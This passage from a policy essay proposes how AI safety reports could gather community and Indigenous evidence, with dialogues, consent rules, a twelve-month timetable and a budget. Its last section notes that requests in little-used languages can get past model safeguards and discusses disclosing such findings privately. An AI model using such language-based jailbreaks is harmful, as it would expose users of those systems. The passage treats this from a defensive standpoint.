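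A short form would make evidence easier to submit and more useful. It could ask which model the person used, on what date and in which language, what they asked, what the system answered, and how they know the answer was wrong or harmful. A midwife could fill this in without writing a paper. The main risk is that people send evidence and never hear what happened to it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, want the UN panel to publish the evidence it receives, which would let contributors check what happened to theirs. Organised campaigns will also send material, so writers should check whether similar submissions describe separate experiences or repeat the same campaign text.

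### While the authors write

A liaison group of writers from different chapters can keep local evidence from being confined to a single box. The case for such a group is only moderately strong, because the IPCC's Working Group II managed without one in AR6. But the authors interviewed by IIED thought progress that depends on individuals is easily lost.

The 2026 Safety Report had three chapters, so a group of five would be enough, with one writer from each chapter and two contributing authors from communities. If they met for half a day every fortnight from late May to early February, the meetings would take about 45 working days in total across the five members. Everyone else might then leave the subject to the group. A safety report could reduce this risk by requiring chapter leads to explain in writing why they rejected any of the group's proposals.

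Dialogues on the first and second drafts let people object while the text can still change. Authors interviewed by IIED described the IPBES dialogues as transformative, especially those that included ceremony and spoken feedback. This suggests the dialogues changed the authors' understanding, but not necessarily what they wrote. Some authors went to Indigenous organisations' own meetings instead of inviting people to one designed by scientists, which saved the hosts a journey. An AI report could likewise send its authors to meetings of a language network or an association of data workers.

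Planning is the largest demand that organisers may overlook. The committee for the Reading workshop first met nine months before the event, and participants there listed visas among the obstacles to such meetings. Organisers should also not count sending people a long draft in English as dialogue. The 2026 Safety Report ran to some 150 pages before its references. Participants need the ten or so passages that concern them, in a language they read well, with a question beside each. Interpreters and trained facilitators matter too, because people with little experience of such meetings may otherwise speak little.

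A less demanding format may work for practitioners. The Fifth National Climate Assessment in the United States held webinars to encourage them to comment on drafts, as well as stakeholder workshops for some chapters. A data worker who can't take three days off could attend an evening webinar.

### Consent, credit and replies

A safety report should copy the IPBES practice of discussing consent before a dialogue and again at the end. It should also show contributors the passages that use their material and give them until a fixed date to correct or withdraw those passages. Some AR6 authors helped produce a compendium that, according to IIED, preserved Indigenous authorship and respected consent, which suggests that this approach is workable. Some evidence will be lost, because some people will refuse and others won't be able to answer in time.

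The form should let contributors choose whether to appear under their own name, under their organisation's name or anonymously. Participants in Reading wanted chapters to acknowledge Indigenous and local contributors by name, not only in the list of references. Being named suits an elder whose community wants recognition, but a data worker with a confidentiality agreement could lose their job over it. Organisers should also not promise contributors any control after publication.

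A published reply to each comment gives reviewers the best evidence of whether anyone listened. The IPCC has done this for tens of thousands of comments, but its briefing calls the task "particularly onerous" (Skea and colleagues). If each reply took ten minutes, the 54,000 comments on Working Group III's AR6 drafts would take one person five years to answer, and 3,000 comments on a safety report would take about 500 hours.

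Replies must also be easy to find, and those at IPBES are not. A searchable page, sorted by section, would solve most of the problem. One reply could cover many identical comments, but a comment marked only "noted" should not count as answered.

### A twelve-month timetable

Suppose a report with about the same staff and length as the 2026 Safety Report started work on 1 March 2027. All the dates below are assumptions.

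| Date | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Extra staff start; questions about scope go to community and practitioner networks |
| 15 March to 30 April | Nominations open for authors and dialogue participants |
| 13–14 April | Online dialogue on scope, with people whom the networks choose |
| 3 May | Writers publish the outline and open the call for evidence |
| 21 May | Chair announces the authors and the liaison group |
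| 1 June | Invitations to the September dialogue go out |
| 30 July | Call for evidence closes |
| 6 September | First draft goes to reviewers |
| 21–23 September | Dialogue on the first draft, in person |
| 8 October | Comments on the first draft close |
| 5 November | Organisers publish the dialogue report, after participants approve it |
| 26 November | Second draft goes to reviewers and contributors |
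| 7–8 December | Dialogue on the second draft, online |
| 17 December | Comments on the second draft close |
| 7 January 2028 | Contributors receive any changed passages |
| 21 January | Last day to correct or withdraw a passage |
| 4 February | Writers close the text |
| 29 February | Report appears, with comments and replies |

The call for nominations lasts about as long as the one for the Reading workshops, and the September participants get sixteen weeks' notice, about the same as the first people invited to Reading. The dialogue report comes out three weeks before the second draft, so writers can cite it. Contributors have the least time in January, when they get two weeks to check changed passages. A village council that meets only once a quarter could miss that deadline, and the writers would then have to use the version it had approved earlier or leave the passage out.

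The IPCC agreed a budget of CHF 200,000 to support 50 people from developing countries and economies in transition at the paired Reading workshops, or CHF 4,000 each. That travel rate is the only figure in the budget below that has a source.

| Item | Calculation | CHF | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel to the September dialogue | 25 people × 4,000 | 100,000 | IPCC rate; number of people is an assumption |
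| Participants' time, all three dialogues | 25 people × 10 days × 400 | 100,000 | Assumption |
| Contributing authors from communities | 6 people × 30 days × 400 | 72,000 | Assumption |
| Extra staff | 2.5 posts × 120,000 | 300,000 | Assumption |
| Translation and interpreting | Lump sum | 60,000 | Assumption |
| Venue and facilitators | Lump sum | 30,000 | Assumption |
| Grants for communities' own meetings | 20 grants × 2,000 | 40,000 | Assumption |
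| Contingency | 10 per cent of the above | 70,200 | Assumption |
| **Total** | | **772,200** | |

One staff member would coordinate the work and another would handle consent and relations with contributors. The half post would provide about 900 hours, enough to cover 400 submissions at an hour each and to draft replies to 3,000 comments at ten minutes each. The 2026 Safety Report named 14 people in its secretariat, so 2.5 more posts would be a noticeable but not enormous addition.

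Travel is only about an eighth of the budget. If people came from places that are expensive to reach, such as the Arctic or the Pacific islands, and fares doubled, the budget would rise by CHF 110,000. Moving the September dialogue online would save at most CHF 143,000, less than a fifth of the budget, and could exclude people. Hughes and colleagues report that when the IPCC's author meetings went online during the pandemic, poor connections cut off some authors from developing countries completely. Most of the budget pays for people's time, and cutting that part would again mean asking communities to work without pay.

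### What does not fit in a year

The timetable keeps three of the four IPBES dialogues and drops the one on framing. Several other practices don't fit. Communities would have no time to host visitors in their own territory or to make decisions that must pass through several families or councils. Partner organisations couldn't run local workshops to record knowledge that nobody had written down. Staff would have to take the findings back to contributors the following year, when they would be busy with the next edition.

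A standing body is one way to avoid this problem. IPBES has its task force, the UN Environment Programme created a similar one for the latest edition of its Global Environment Outlook, and IIED's interviewees wanted a permanent, funded and multilingual body for the IPCC. For AI, such a body could maintain relationships between editions and ask a Hausa or Māori speaker about a new finding within days. It could also help researchers and communities publish evidence well before the next deadline. Assuming twelve members each work 20 days a year at CHF 400 a day, the body would cost CHF 96,000 a year before any staff. However, those twelve people may come to decide whose knowledge gets heard, and fixed terms and selection by outside networks would only partly prevent this.

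A separate, slower report could spend two or three years on questions that change less quickly than AI models do. It might cover who controls language data, how clinics and schools respond when a system fails, or how data centres affect rivers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, supports this kind of division, arguing that no single effort can be inclusive, fast, coherent and rigorous all at once, and that several efforts should complement each other. But officials with little time may read only the annual report, so its writers would need to respond to the slower report's findings each year. The UN panel's thematic briefs are not a substitute for the slower report, because they get less scientific scrutiny than the panel's annual reports and are meant to share news quickly.

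In an Indigenous-led assessment, Indigenous Peoples choose the questions, judge the evidence and write the text. Canada's *For Our Future* (2024) did this for climate change, and presents guiding principles that several Indigenous cultures share. An AI report could cite a similar assessment without changing any of its own rules. Participants in Reading discussed Indigenous-led regional assessments that would feed into global ones, but doubted that the IPCC could do this fully within AR7.

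This arrangement gives Indigenous Peoples the most control and the international report's team the least. An Indigenous-led team would be entitled to decide that jailbreaks matter less than who owns recordings of its elders. Canada also had well-organised national bodies and a national climate assessment to attach the work to. Many countries have neither, so a global report that relied on such assessments would mostly include the views of Peoples who already have resources. Local communities and practitioners would need a different arrangement.

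The standing body should come first, because the other two depend on relationships that take years to build. The UN panel has a broader mandate, so it is best suited to host that body and produce a slower report. The Safety Report could adopt the twelve-month version for the sections where local evidence matters and cite the slower report for the rest. If an Indigenous network wants to lead an assessment, governments could fund it without waiting for the UN panel or the Safety Report.

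### Would this slow or blur the report?

The Safety Report already takes a year, and most of the extra work for a dialogue could be done during the drafting. That would limit the delay, which matters because developers release new models so often that a late report may describe systems nobody uses any more. Urgent news can go in shorter updates, two of which followed the January 2025 edition. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) lists Old Ways New, the Indigenous-founded consultancy, among the Australian contributors, so such an organisation can take part quickly if the writers already know it.

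This answer works less well for the evidence itself. A community may test a chatbot in June and find by February that the company has replaced it. Contributors could repeat their tests in January, but only if they have time and access to the new model. No one could have convened a dialogue in time for the UN panel's September brief on the breach at Hugging Face, which was published within months of the event. A brief like that should go ahead without a dialogue.

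Technical readers may also fear that local material will crowd out findings on cyberattacks or loss of control. The Carnegie Endowment warns that appealing to every audience means covering many topics, which makes a report somewhat less coherent. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025), who belongs to the Safety Report's writing group, proposes a narrower process in which the leading machine learning conference would run consensus-building pilots modelled on the IPCC. People with similar training should reach consensus more easily, but readers would learn less from it about problems that those people rarely encounter.

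Writers can limit dilution by using local evidence only where it bears on a claim, such as the claim that safeguards work "across languages". But pages and readers' attention are limited, so writers will sometimes have to choose something else to cut. Tucker and colleagues make the opposite complaint about the UN panel, which they say put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and gave much less attention to the harms that existing systems spread across society. Dilution is therefore a stronger objection to adding local evidence to the Safety Report, which chose a narrow scope, than to adding it to the work of a UN panel that covers seven domains.

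### Who might capture it?

Adding participants gives people with an agenda more chances to influence the process. At an IPCC approval session in 1995, observers saw an American industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in ways that seemed to delay agreement. The IPCC then restricted how non-governmental organisations could intervene. Some governments can also dominate others. Hughes and colleagues report that about 120 of the 195 members attend plenary sessions, but only around 40 take an active part in decisions and approvals.

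A further problem for AI is that companies employ many of the experts and produce much of the evidence. Oweke counted four of the UN panel's 40 members whose primary jobs were at large US technology companies. In July, Tucker and colleagues found that the preliminary report listed its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and included no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture.

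The best defence against conflicts of interest is to publish every contributor's interests, the evidence they submit and the replies they receive, because readers can allow for interests they know about. Existing bodies disclose interests to different degrees. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of declarations, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports, and the IPCC keeps individual forms confidential but has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend the most open version for the UN panel. The same rules should apply to community organisations, campaign groups and data workers' unions. A community that wants control of its language data has an interest, as does every other contributor.

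Disclosure doesn't remove influence, so Tucker and colleagues also want rules on when members must stand aside, and pooled funding that ties no government's money to a particular output. An AI report can limit government influence further by not giving governments line-by-line approval. Some people consulted for the AMR study thought that letting governments approve the outline and review drafts would secure enough support, and that authors could then decide the final text. However, governments may feel less bound by a text they didn't negotiate. Reviewing and approving reports gives officials a sense of ownership, and disclosure rules can't make them read a report they had no part in.

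### Too few people, and too much disclosed

The twelve-month plan could exhaust the people it is meant to include. The few Indigenous scholars active in climate assessments are already overcommitted, and IIED warns that repeated consultation can cause burnout and erode trust. The budget pays for 250 days of participants' time and 180 days of contributing authors' time. If the same ten people did all of this work, each would spend 43 days a year on one report.

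Paying Indigenous experts helps, and so does asking for their input less often. The Safety Report and the UN panel, whose leadership already overlaps, could share a dialogue. Staff could read what Indigenous networks have already published before asking them to repeat it. Reading participants added that support staff should do much of the work of any standing body, so that it doesn't all fall to Indigenous authors. Fellowships and mentoring might create more experts, which these measures don't, but they take years. A shared dialogue also means that two reports draw on the same 25 people. Some editions should leave a question out and state that nobody suitable was free to answer it.

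The last difficulty is security. If a contributor shows that a request in a little-used language gets past a model's safeguards, publishing the exact wording would give attackers a method. Writers can publish the language, the type of harm and the success rate, and send the details privately to the developer and a government safety institute. They could mark the entry as withheld in the public list of comments, with the reason and a date for reviewing the decision. Carnegie notes that insisting on peer-reviewed research excludes companies' most current information, so a report will need a way to handle confidential evidence in any case.

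Under this arrangement, readers have to trust a finding they can't check, and companies may describe embarrassing failures as security risks. An independent reviewer with access to the full evidence would help with both problems. The hardest cases involve languages with very few speakers. Even if a report says only that a model is unsafe in one of these languages, attackers learn where to look, and if few speakers test AI systems, readers may be able to work out who reported the fault. That person may also not want the details to go to a company or a government. Organisers should settle who can receive the details before the test, because once someone has found a dangerous weakness, a refusal to share it leaves everyone who uses the system exposed.
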